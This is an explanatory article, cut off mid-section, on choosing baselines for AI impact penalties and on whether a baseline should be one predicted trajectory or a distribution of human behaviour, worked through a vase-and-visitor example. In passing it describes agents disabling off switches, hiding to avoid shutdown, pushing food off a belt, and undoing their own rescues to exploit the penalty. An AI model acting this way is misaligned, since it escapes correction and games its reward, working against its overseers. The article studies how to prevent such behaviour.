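# Single predictions or distributions of human behaviour in the baselines of AI impact penalties

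## Impact penalties, baselines and simulated people

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world relative to a baseline, which is the state or course of events used for comparison. Researchers proposed these penalties for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. If an agent is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room, it loses no reward by breaking a vase that stands in the way. Designers can't list every such object in advance, so they use the penalty to apply a general rule that the agent should do its task and otherwise leave things as they would have been.

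How things would have been is easy to work out when the agent is the only thing that moves. It is much harder when people share the environment, because the designer then has to predict what those people would have done, and they could have done many things. The field has not agreed on whether that prediction should be a single course of events or a range of them with a probability for each. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who led much of the early work on side effects, told the podcast AXRP that the choice of baseline was "still very much an open question", and she listed randomness in the environment among the parts she had not solved.

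### The penalised reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward that the agent receives at each time step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at step t (where the robot stands, whether the vase is whole), and aₜ is the agent's action. The task reward r rewards progress on the task. The action leads to a new state sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same step. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between these two states as a number, and β sets the weight of that number relative to the task reward.

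A flat ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, however much anyone wanted one, because it has to break eggs. If the penalty is instead weighted by a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, while the second or two saved by walking through the vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Finding a suitable β is awkward in practice. Krakovna and her co-authors tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 in small simulated grid worlds and kept the best one for each. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn that the common practice of starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful can jump straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight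 with one that is adjusted while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. None of these ways of setting the weight corrects a badly chosen baseline.

The deviation measure can take many forms. Relative reachability, the measure in the 2018 paper, averages over all states of the environment how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. In its standard form it counts only losses. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead measures how far the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals differs from the baseline, counting gains as well as losses. It counts gains because an agent that hides to avoid being switched off has gained abilities relative to the baseline, and a measure of losses alone would not penalise it.

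### Three baselines

The simplest candidate is the starting-state baseline, the state of the world when the agent began. It fails as soon as anything else changes, because the penalty counts that change against the agent. Turner and his co-authors give the example of a clock's moving hands. In a toy restaurant that Krakovna and her co-authors built, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person who eats it. Under several penalties with a starting-state baseline, the agent learned to push the dish off the belt before it arrived. These penalties created an interference incentive, which is a reward for preventing events that the agent did not cause.

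The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline can cause problems when a robot is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. The robot can therefore do best by lifting the vase off the belt, collecting the reward and putting it back, which is known as offsetting.

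Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop the robot from undoing its rescue. This baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Once the vase is safely on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, so the robot is penalised for the rescue at most once and gains nothing by undoing it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise version for much the same reasons.

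It needs a supplement, though, because effects can arrive late. If a robot drops a vase from a high-rise, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the pavement, doing nothing would no longer save it. Designers can solve this with inaction rollouts, which are step-by-step simulations in which the agent stays passive throughout. The designer runs one rollout from the state that the action produced and another from the state that inaction would have produced, and compares them. The vase shatters in only the first, so the agent is penalised as soon as it drops the vase. Turner and his co-authors ran their rollouts to the ninth time step and compared the final states. Krakovna and her co-authors, in their 2018 paper, instead sum over the whole rollout, giving the state k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later states count for less.

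Neither inaction baseline is clearly better. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the robot has no incentive to close the door. The paper therefore returns to a baseline of inaction from the start.

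Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and a penalty that uses the crash as its baseline won't penalise the agent for spilling the coffee. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it should represent what happens by default, good or bad, because the agent does not cause the bad outcomes it merely fails to prevent. The disagreement matters a good deal when other people are involved, because a baseline that represents the default should include their accidents.

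### When there is a person in the room

A vase on a belt moves at the belt's speed, so anyone who knows that speed knows the baseline. Everything in the 2018 experiments was this predictable, because the agent had a perfect model of its world and the hungry person always ate whatever reached the end of the belt. The formula for adding up a rollout in those experiments relies on a function I(s), which returns the one state that follows state s when the agent does nothing. No such function exists for a visitor who may or may not bump into a vase, because several different states can follow the same s, and how likely each one is depends on the visitor.

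The notation in the literature already allows the baseline to be a distribution. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency* that when the environment is partly random, the inaction baseline is in general a random variable, meaning a quantity whose possible values each have a probability. Lindner and his co-authors also define both inaction baselines through a distribution over states. Obtaining that distribution is a separate problem. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues let their agents learn the effects of inaction by trying it, and assumed that nothing changed in any state where the agent had not yet tried it. This assumption did no harm in their grid of squares, but in a kitchen with a cook it would amount to predicting that the cook stands still.

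Even a baseline with no AI in it contains a guess about what some humans do next. In the oldest version of the inaction baseline, from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015) by Armstrong and Levinstein, the signal that turns the AI on has to pass through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of getting lost. The baseline is the probability distribution over worlds given that the signal was lost. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that the engineers in such a world would probably just try again. Predicting what people do without the AI is also slightly different from predicting what they do when it is present but does nothing, since, as Lindner and his co-authors point out, the mere presence of an agent can influence its environment. For example, a guest may well walk differently through a room with an idle robot in the corner.

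Every version needs a human model, which is a predictor that gives the probabilities of a person's next actions in a situation. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form: the model takes in everything done and observed so far and outputs a probability for each possible next action. To produce a rollout, the simulator gives the model the situation with the agent idle, draws one action from those probabilities, works out the physical result, adds both to the history and repeats.

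The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Suppose a visitor passes close to the vase on 20% of evenings, and on half of those evenings knocks it over and breaks it. The probability that the vase breaks on a given evening is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A simulator that always picks the likelier action at each step never simulates the visitor passing close to the vase, so the vase never breaks in its simulations.

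A baseline of this kind exists for recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or articles to show. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trains a model on users' past interactions to predict their next preferences and choices. It then simulates how preferences would drift under a reference policy, averages the predictions across the simulated users, and penalises a recommender for pulling preferences away from that drift. The reference policy stands in for inaction because a recommender has no obvious way of doing nothing. The penalised recommenders left preferences closer to the drift under the reference policy. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check the model's estimates against estimates computed with full knowledge of how preferences change. With real users they could check only the predicted choices,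 though errors in those turned out to be a good indicator of how misspecified the model was.

### Two meanings of "human counterfactual"

For the baseline of an impact penalty, the relevant human counterfactual is what the people around an AI would have done had the AI not acted. The term can also mean what a person would have done in the AI's place, and the two senses are easy to confuse because both require a model of human behaviour.

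Cohen and his co-authors ask what a person would have done in the AI's place. They examine a method that penalises an agent when the probabilities of its actions stray from those of a trusted person, or in practice from those of a model trained to predict that person. The method compares two ways of acting and does not directly compare states of the room. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy whose reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

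A baseline based on what a person would do in the robot's place can favour the opposite action from an inaction baseline. A careful caretaker in the robot's place may well move the vase to a high shelf before the guests arrive. A robot that stays close to her behaviour would move it too, and the vase would survive every evening. If the robot did nothing, the guests would sometimes break the vase, and an inaction baseline has to include those evenings.

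### The visitor and the vase

An appendix to the 2020 paper by Krakovna and her co-authors has a small example that puts exact numbers on the problem. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The appendix is slightly inconsistent, because a few lines later 10% is the chance that the person walks in at all. In the version used from here on, the person comes every evening and has a 10% chance of knocking over the vase each time.

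A robot works in a room with a vase that is whole at the start of the evening. If nothing interferes, a visitor comes in and breaks the vase on 10% of evenings. The robot chooses what to do once, before the visitor arrives, so the baselines "nothing from the start" and "nothing in place of the latest action" are the same. The rollout ends when the visitor goes home. The robot earns the same task reward whatever it chooses, so only the penalty can differ between its options. The probability that the vase ends up broken, given the robot's action, is q.

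| What the robot does | Who breaks the vase | q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The visitor, on 10% of evenings | 0.1 |
| Blocks the visitor | Nobody | 0 |
| Blocks the visitor and breaks the vase itself on 10% of evenings | The robot | 0.1 |

In the last row, the robot chooses at random which evenings to break a vase, regardless of what the visitor would have done. Over a hundred evenings it breaks about ten vases, as many as the visitor would have broken.

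Damage is 1 if the vase's state at the end of the evening differs from its state in the baseline, and 0 otherwise. Like the measure of Turner and his co-authors, this rule counts differences in both directions, so a whole vase where the baseline has a broken one counts as much as a broken vase where the baseline has a whole one. A rule that counted only losses would never penalize the robot for keeping the visitor out.

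In the 2020 paper, the agent is supposed to leave the person alone in the 10% of cases and leave the vase alone in the other 90%, so doing nothing should score better than both alternatives. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Even a perfect human model predicts a whole vase with probability 0.9 and a broken one with probability 0.1, so the designer still has to decide what the damage rule should compare with the actual vase.

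## What happens when the baseline is a single predicted trajectory

The simplest way to turn "the vase breaks on one evening in ten" into a baseline is to reduce the forecast to a point prediction, a single trajectory or value. A designer can use the most probable trajectory, in which the visitor leaves the vase alone. She can also average over all trajectories, or have the simulator draw one at random according to the probabilities in the human model. In the vase example, all three methods give the robot a reason to keep the visitor out.

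### Three predictions, one incentive

Let x = 1 if the real vase is broken at the end of the evening and x = 0 if it is whole, and let b be the same quantity in the baseline. The damage rule is then |x − b|.

With the most probable trajectory, b = 0. Damage is 1 whenever the real vase breaks, so the expected penalty is q.

If the baseline is the average outcome, b = 0.1, which represents a vase that is "10% broken". No real vase is ever in this state, so the robot receives a penalty every evening, 0.1 if the vase survives and 0.9 if it breaks. If the vase breaks with probability q, the expected penalty is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

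With a random draw, b is 1 on 10% of evenings, independently of what happens in the real room. The robot gets a penalty of 1 when only one of the two vases breaks. This is the real vase with probability 0.9q and the simulated one with probability 0.1(1 − q), so the expected penalty is again 0.1 + 0.8q.

| What the robot does | q | Most probable | Average | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
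| Blocks the visitor | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Blocks the visitor and breaks the vase itself on 10% of evenings | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

When the baseline is a random draw, a robot that does nothing receives an average penalty of 0.18, because the real visitor and the simulated one each have an accident on one evening in ten, but seldom on the same evening. This is the noise floor, the penalty an agent receives when it has had no effect, and a correction to the deviation measure can remove it. If the noise added the same amount to every action's penalty, it would not change which action is best. But the robot can lower its penalty from 0.18 to 0.1 by standing in the doorway to block the visitor. With a penalty weight β of 10, it would give up as much as 0.8 points of task reward each evening to do so, or as much as 1 point if the baseline were the most probable trajectory.

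Krakovna and colleagues gave a formal test for interference incentives in 2020. The test removes the task reward, so the agent receives only the reward or penalty meant to prevent side effects. An interference incentive exists if any policy (a rule for choosing actions) then scores better from the initial state than the baseline policy does. All three point predictions fail the test because blocking scores better than doing nothing. Counting only losses doesn't remove the incentive. The expected penalty against a random draw becomes 0.9q, which is still lowest when the vase never breaks.

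The robot protects the vase only because the visitor usually does no harm. If the visitor breaks it with probability p, and it ends up broken with probability q when the robot acts, the expected penalty against a random draw is p + (1 − 2p)q. The second term becomes negative once p exceeds one half. Suppose a clumsier visitor breaks the vase on 60% of evenings. The most probable baseline is now a broken vase, the expected penalty is 1 − q, and the robot does best by breaking the vase whenever the visitor doesn't. Using the average or a random draw as the baseline creates the same incentive, with an expected penalty of 0.6 − 0.2q. The robot is therefore encouraged to make the likelier outcome certain, whether the vase is intact or broken in that outcome.

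A random draw has another weakness if the robot can see the draw before it acts. The robot can then block the visitor every evening and break the vase itself whenever the simulated vase is broken. About ten vases still break in a hundred evenings, all of them broken by the robot, and its penalty is zero every time.

### An average can describe an impossible evening

A prediction that the vase is 10% broken is odd but fairly harmless. Averaging causes more serious errors when the simulator must compute what happens next. Suppose the vase stands on a small table in the middle of the room and the visitor always walks round it, a metre to the left on half the evenings and a metre to the right on the rest. The average path runs straight through the table. A simulator that applies the laws of physics to this path will predict that the visitor knocks the vase over every evening, though the real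 visitor never does.

With that baseline, a robot that does nothing receives a penalty of 1 every evening, and one that smashes the vase receives none. If the designer had instead computed the penalty for each real path and then averaged, doing nothing would have had a penalty of zero. In general, the penalty at the mean path equals the mean of the penalties only when the penalty is linear in whatever is averaged. The average and the random draw gave the same answer before because |x − b| is linear in b for a vase that ends up either whole or broken. If the difference is squared, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.8q for the average baseline but still 0.1 + 0.8q for the draw.

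Bishop (1994) pointed out in *Mixture density networks* that the average of several correct values need not be correct, and proposed that networks predict the whole conditional distribution rather than only the average. The problem still matters for models of human behaviour because some common training losses lead them to predict an average path.

Averages are still enough for some planners. *Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) compares models that output a full distribution over the next state, a random sample from it, or only its expected value. It describes each state by a list of numbers, called features, and proves that a planner loses nothing by using the expected features if its estimate of how good a state is (its value function) is linear in them. In the paper's example of what an expectation leaves out, two features are each present half the time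 but never together. Their expected values are both one half, which doesn't show that they never occur together. Adding a third feature for "both present" fixes this, because its expected value is zero.

The same remedy would work in the visitor example. A feature for "hits the table" averages to zero over the real paths, so a penalty computed from that average does not include a false collision. But someone has to think of the feature beforehand, and impact penalties were meant to spare designers from having to list such features.

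### How the early experiments avoided the problem

The experiments that made inaction baselines look good included people, but each person could act in only one way. The sushi restaurant is the clearest example. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and it loses no points for moving. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt, so any systematic preference between the two routes must come from the penalty.

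Krakovna and colleagues scored leaving the dish alone as 1 and removing it as 0, and averaged the scores over 20 training runs. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility, the measure of Turner and his co-authors, both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. A cruder measure, which counts only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, caused no interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choice.

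These experiments relied on determinism both in the perfect model of the environment and in how the agent learned which states it could reach from which others. The agent recorded every transition it saw and updated the shortest paths. The paper notes that this approximation assumes a deterministic environment. If a visitor broke a vase one time in ten, the method would record the broken vase as a state the agent could reliably reach.

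The recursive formula that Krakovna and her co-authors used to add up a rollout needs each state to have exactly one successor under inaction. This assumption failed in one environment, where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. They therefore gave no results there for the stepwise inaction baseline and pointed to those of Turner and his co-authors, who had used rollouts without the recursion. With a baseline of inaction from the start of the episode, agents disabled the switch when the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty counted changes in both directions.

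Turner and colleagues ran a similar interference test with a pallet moving towards a person. Only the variant with a starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. Their planning agents also had perfect models.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) replaced the penalty with a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with the plain version of this reward removed the dish in every episode. They then added a reference agent that starts from the baseline state, and gave credit for a future task only when both agents could complete it. After this change, the agent never touched the dish. When a neural network estimated the reward instead of an exact calculation, adding the reference agent reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode.

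They also proved that the reference agent removes the interference incentive in any deterministic environment. If the real agent needs n steps to finish a task and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of the two, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The reward therefore cannot exceed γ to the power n′. An agent that follows the baseline policy ends up where the reference agent starts, so n = n′ and it receives that maximum.

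The last step of the proof fails when a visitor is in the room, because two runs of "do nothing" can end differently. Take a future task that needs a whole vase, such as arranging flowers, and ignore the discount. If the real evening and the reference evening are independent, both vases are whole with probability 0.9(1 − q), where q is the probability that the real vase breaks. That is 0.81 if the robot does nothing and 0.9 if it blocks the visitor. The robot therefore has an incentive to interfere, even though the method provably removes that incentive when nothing is random. Krakovna and her co-authors restricted their claim to the deterministic case and left the general one to future work.

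So these experiments are good evidence against the starting-state baseline. They provide little evidence about whether one trajectory can represent a person's behaviour, because the only person whose behaviour mattered to the baseline could do only one thing.

### Where one prediction is enough

Some human behaviour is close to deterministic too, at least for a moment. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found that assuming a pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction could beat the best neural networks of the time. The predicted position is the present position plus velocity times elapsed time. Those networks are now old, but the method is still in use. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a planner for robots that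 move among people. The planner predicts one constant-velocity path for each person walking straight, and for people walking in circles it continues the circle.

A short horizon helps, as the vase example shows. When the baseline is a random draw, doing nothing incurs a penalty of 2p(1 − p). At the start of the evening p is 0.1, so the penalty is 0.18. A second before the visitor passes the table, when their line of travel clearly misses it, p may be 0.01 and the penalty about 0.02, which leaves the robot little to gain by interfering.

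A single predicted trajectory can be much less reliable over longer horizons. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) tested predictions of pedestrians' final destinations. Assuming constant velocity gave the right destination 39% of the time, while a model that predicted a distribution over destinations included the right one 95% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the distribution, because a forecast that names several places has more chances to include the right one. Still, a prediction that is right 39% of the time is a poor basis for deciding what a robot has changed.

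A navigation planner can also observe where the pedestrian has gone and start its next prediction from there. Nothing corrects an impact penalty's baseline in this way, because once the robot has blocked the doorway, nobody can observe what the visitor would have done in the room. The designer can't just shorten the rollout either, because a robot that shuts the door at seven o'clock may be preventing an accident at nine.

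A single trajectory also takes less computation and memory than a distribution. Wan and his co-authors note that if a state has m features, its average is m numbers, its second moments fill an m × m table and its third moments an m × m × m block. For a hundred features, that means a hundred numbers, then ten thousand, then a million. Sampling avoids storing these moments but needs many rollouts. With ten independent rollouts of the vase evening, there is a 35% chance that the vase breaks in none of them, and it takes 22 to bring that chance below 10%. A designer would much rather run one rollout than many, because the penalty has to be computed for every action the robot considers.

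A point prediction is probably adequate for the half second in which a robot arm reaches past a seated person, but a whole evening in a shared room is too long to predict this way.

### Penalties that compare expected values

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, avoids much of the trouble without simulating a distribution of evenings. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function Rᵢ. The Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total reward, discounted over time, if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues goal i as well as it can. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty before scaling is

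Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 if the vase is whole at the end of the evening, and ignore the discount. The robot acts only once, so the Q-value of an action is the probability that the vase survives, 1 − q, where q is the probability that it breaks. This is 0.9 for doing nothing, so the penalty for an action is |0.1 − q|. Doing nothing has a penalty of zero, so there is no noise floor, and blocking the visitor has a penalty of 0.1, so the robot has no reason to interfere.

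The average baseline failed because it compared one real vase with an average vase. Attainable utility preservation averages both sides before it subtracts. But its Q-values must be averages over real outcomes, not values computed at an average outcome. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) shows that planning with expected next states fails for action values such as Q-values when the environment is random. Suppose a vase is equally likely to be in the left or the right cupboard, and the robot can see which before it opens one. The robot finds the vase every time, but at the average state, with half a vase in each cupboard, either choice appears to be worth only half as much.

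Delayed effects bring the baseline problem back. If the robot could also act later in the evening, the Q-value of doing nothing now would include the benefit of protecting the vase later, perhaps by blocking the visitor a minute from now. Blocking the visitor at once would then appear to change nothing. Turner and his co-authors met the same difficulty with their off switch. With their discount of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when comparing a single step, but 250 when comparing with actual shutdown. They solved this with inaction rollouts. But if each rollout is a single random evening, the vase's Q-value at the end is 1 or 0, and two independent evenings of doing nothing differ by 0.18 on average. The designer therefore has to average the Q-values over many simulated evenings before subtracting, which requires the distribution.

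*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the one-step version in an environment with randomness. It used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a large grid, and in one task "spawners" create yellow cells at random. The penalty compared learned Q-values for a single auxiliary goal and used no simulated baseline trajectory. On the task with spawners, the agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without a penalty and caused 39% of its side effects, measured by the disturbance to green cells. An agent penalized for every difference from the starting state usually earned no reward on that task, although it had often caused fewer side effects than the Q-value method on the static tasks. These results are encouraging, but a spawner is much simpler than a person, and the agents were tested on the same levels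 they had trained on.

Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a different detailed future, so a penalty on differences between states discourages every action. A penalty on differences between expected values is also less prone to this problem. For example, a robot that crosses the hall may delay the visitor by half a second and so change which evenings end in an accident, but if the chance of an accident remains one in ten, the expected values don't change.

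Because of the same insensitivity, the penalty also fails to detect substitution. A robot that keeps the visitor out and breaks the vase itself on 10% of evenings has q = 0.1, so its penalty is |0.1 − 0.1| = 0, the same as for doing nothing. Adding any number of auxiliary goals defined on the vase's final state would not distinguish the two cases, because the final states have the same probabilities in both.

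Other changes go unpenalised only because the auxiliary goals are too coarse. Suppose there are ten vases, the visitor breaks exactly one every evening, and the auxiliary reward is the number left whole, so its expected value is 9. If the robot keeps the visitor out but takes a one-in-ten risk of smashing all ten, the expected value is still 9 and the penalty is zero. A reward of 1 for having at least one vase survive would expose the difference, since its expected value would fall from 1 to 0.9. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends the method from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions, which gives designers more freedom to include such a goal, though they still have to think of it.

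## The three sources of spread in human behaviour

A penalty that compares expected values needs a distribution over what people would have done. In the vase example, this distribution can be described by one number, a 10% chance of breakage, and that number can be right for quite different reasons.

One source of spread is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is the variation that remains even when the model of the person is correct. Even if the designer knows the visitor well, nobody can tell beforehand on which evening the visitor will turn round too quickly with a coat over one arm.

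Now suppose the designer has only a few weeks of records, and two models fit them equally well. In one the visitor breaks the vase on 5% of evenings, in the other on 15%. The average is still 10%, but part of the spread now comes from ignorance about which model is correct, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

Spread can also come from lasting differences between people, which is called population heterogeneity. For example, one in ten visitors to a house might break the vase on every visit, while the rest never touch anything. An unfamiliar visitor then has a 10% chance of breaking the vase, even though each visitor's own chance is either 0% or 100%.

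Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between chance and ignorance with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa", which means either "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each meaning a probability of one half, just as for the coin. They could resolve their uncertainty about the word with a dictionary, but no reference book would tell them how the coin will land. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also show how averaging hides this difference. If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, the probability of heads is one half, the same as for a coin known to be fair. Similarly, a model of human behaviour that outputs only "10%" doesn't show whether that figure reflects chance or ignorance.

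### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance separates chance from ignorance. Let x be 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it does not, and let m be the model of the visitor, about which the designer is unsure. Then

Var(x) = E[Var(x | m)] + Var(E[x | m])

The first term, the average of the variances that the models predict, measures chance. The second term, the variance of the models' mean predictions, measures ignorance.

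An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 under the 5% model and 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 under the 15% model. If the designer finds the two models equally credible, chance contributes the average of these variances, 0.0875. Each model's mean is 0.05 away from the overall mean of 0.1, so ignorance contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, which brings the total variance to 0.09.

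The total variance is 0.09 for any set of models that average 10%, because it depends only on the overall probability. A designer who gives 90% credence to "never breaks anything" and 10% to "always breaks something" also gets 0.09, all of it from ignorance about which model is right.

In the 5% and 15% case, ignorance makes up less than 3% of the variance for a single evening, but its share grows with the number of evenings. Suppose the host replaces the vase after each accident, and evenings are independent once the model is fixed. The number of breakages in n evenings then has a variance of 0.0875n + 0.0025n², where the first term comes from chance and the second from ignorance. The ignorance term grows faster because a wrong model is wrong in the same direction every evening, while lucky and unlucky evenings partly cancel. The two terms are equal at 35 evenings, and at 100 evenings chance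 contributes 8.75 and ignorance 25.

Researchers who work with neural networks often use entropy in place of variance. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is; for an event with probability p it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out both versions for networks whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The entropy version is

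H(x) = E[H(x | m)] + I(x; m)

The last term is the mutual information between outcome and model, which is the average amount the designer would learn from one evening's result about which model is right. For the two models of the visitor, the total is 0.469 bits, of which 0.448 comes from chance and 0.021 from ignorance.

Depeweg and his co-authors used the split to decide where to collect more data. On a small simulated system with uneven noise, a network trained on data chosen by mutual information predicted held-out cases better than one trained on data chosen by total uncertainty (an average log-likelihood of 1.18 against 0.57). On a problem whose noise had two peaks, the two criteria worked about equally well. Similarly, if the spread in a baseline comes mostly from ignorance, it is worth recording more evenings before trusting the simulator.

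Which version to use depends on the designer's goal. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the loss used to score predictions determines the measure of uncertainty. Squared error gives variance, and a logarithmic score on predicted probabilities gives entropy. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers variance because mutual information has awkward properties as a measure of ignorance. For instance, it is not highest when ignorance is complete.

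Neither version works with only one model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a language model in use is a single set of weights, so the mutual information is always zero and all the uncertainty counts as chance, even where the model lacks knowledge. A designer who simulates the visitor with one network therefore has to measure ignorance another way, for example with an ensemble of separately trained networks.

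### Ten visits by the same person

Lasting differences between people make no difference to a single evening with a stranger. They matter a great deal once the same person returns.

Suppose the same visitor comes on ten evenings, and the host replaces the vase whenever it breaks. If every visitor has an independent 10% chance of breaking the vase on each visit, the ten visits produce one breakage on average, with a variance of 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. The probability of no breakage is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If instead one visitor in ten always breaks the vase and the others never do, the average is still one, but the count is either ten or zero. The variance is then 0.1 × (10 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 1)² = 9, and the probability of no breakage is 90%.

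*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two people forecasting coin tosses. The first believes that each toss independently has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. The second believes that there is a 2/3 chance the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance it always lands tails. Their forecasts for any single toss are identical, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of (1/3)¹⁰ and the second gives it 1/3. Telling them apart therefore requires checking the joint forecast, which covers all the tosses together.

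Their second example involves people, but its numbers are invented. A recommender can suggest two of four films to a user who is equally likely to be either of two types. One film delights the first type and bores the second, and another does the reverse. The other two appeal moderately to both types. The user has a 62% chance of liking each moderate film, against 50% for each divisive one. But a user shown both moderate films has more than a 10% chance of liking neither, while a user shown both divisive films is almost certain to like one. This result depends on the user's type staying the same from one film to the next.

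A simulator must therefore draw the person's type once per rollout and keep it. If it draws the type again at each visit, every visit has an independent 10% chance of an accident, and the simulator models ten identical, slightly clumsy people instead of one clumsy person and nine careful ones.

This mistake can make the penalty for real damage too small. Suppose nobody replaces the vase, and the penalty is the difference between the probability that it is broken after ten visits if the robot acts and the probability if the robot does nothing. In the mixed population the correct baseline is 10%, so a robot that smashes the vase on the first evening receives a penalty of 0.9. If the simulator redraws the type at each visit, it predicts a 65% probability that the vase would have been broken anyway, and the penalty falls to 0.35.

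Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, faced the same choice with models of physical systems. They trained five networks on different resamples of the same data and used them to simulate many trajectories. In one variant, each trajectory switched to a randomly chosen network at every step. In the other, it kept one network throughout, which fits the assumption that the true dynamics do not change during a trajectory. Keeping the network fixed also makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because trajectories that share a network differ by chance, while differences between the networks' average trajectories come from ignorance of the true dynamics.

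A human model that uses the whole history can keep a person's behaviour consistent without an explicit type. In the population with one clumsy visitor in ten, a correct model predicts a 10% chance of an accident on the first visit. For every later visit, it predicts 100% if the first visit ended in an accident and 0% if it didn't. If half the visitors instead break the vase 5% of the time and half 15%, one accident raises the forecast only from 10% to 12.5%. A model with a short memory loses this information, so the designer has to supply the type.

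That last population has the same averages as the two rival models of a single visitor, and over ten visits by one person the number of breakages has the same variance, 1.125. The variances differ when ten different people visit. If the visitors really differ, their differences average out and the variance drops to 0.9. If the designer doesn't know whether visitors in general break the vase 5% or 15% of the time, the error applies to all ten and the variance stays at 1.125. So the simulator has to draw a new breakage rate for each visitor in the first case, but a single rate for all ten in the second.

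| Source of spread | In the vase example | When the simulator draws it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The same visitor has an accident on some evenings and not on others | At every step | Nothing, for a given set of observations |
| Population heterogeneity | Some visitors are clumsier than others | Once per rollout for each person | Getting to know the person |
| Ignorance | Visitors in general may have a 5% or a 15% rate | Once per rollout for everyone | More data of the right kind |

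### Can chance and ignorance be separated at all?

There is a long dispute behind the table entry "for a given set of observations". The more an observer learns about a person, the less of the spread in that person's behaviour the observer attributes to chance.

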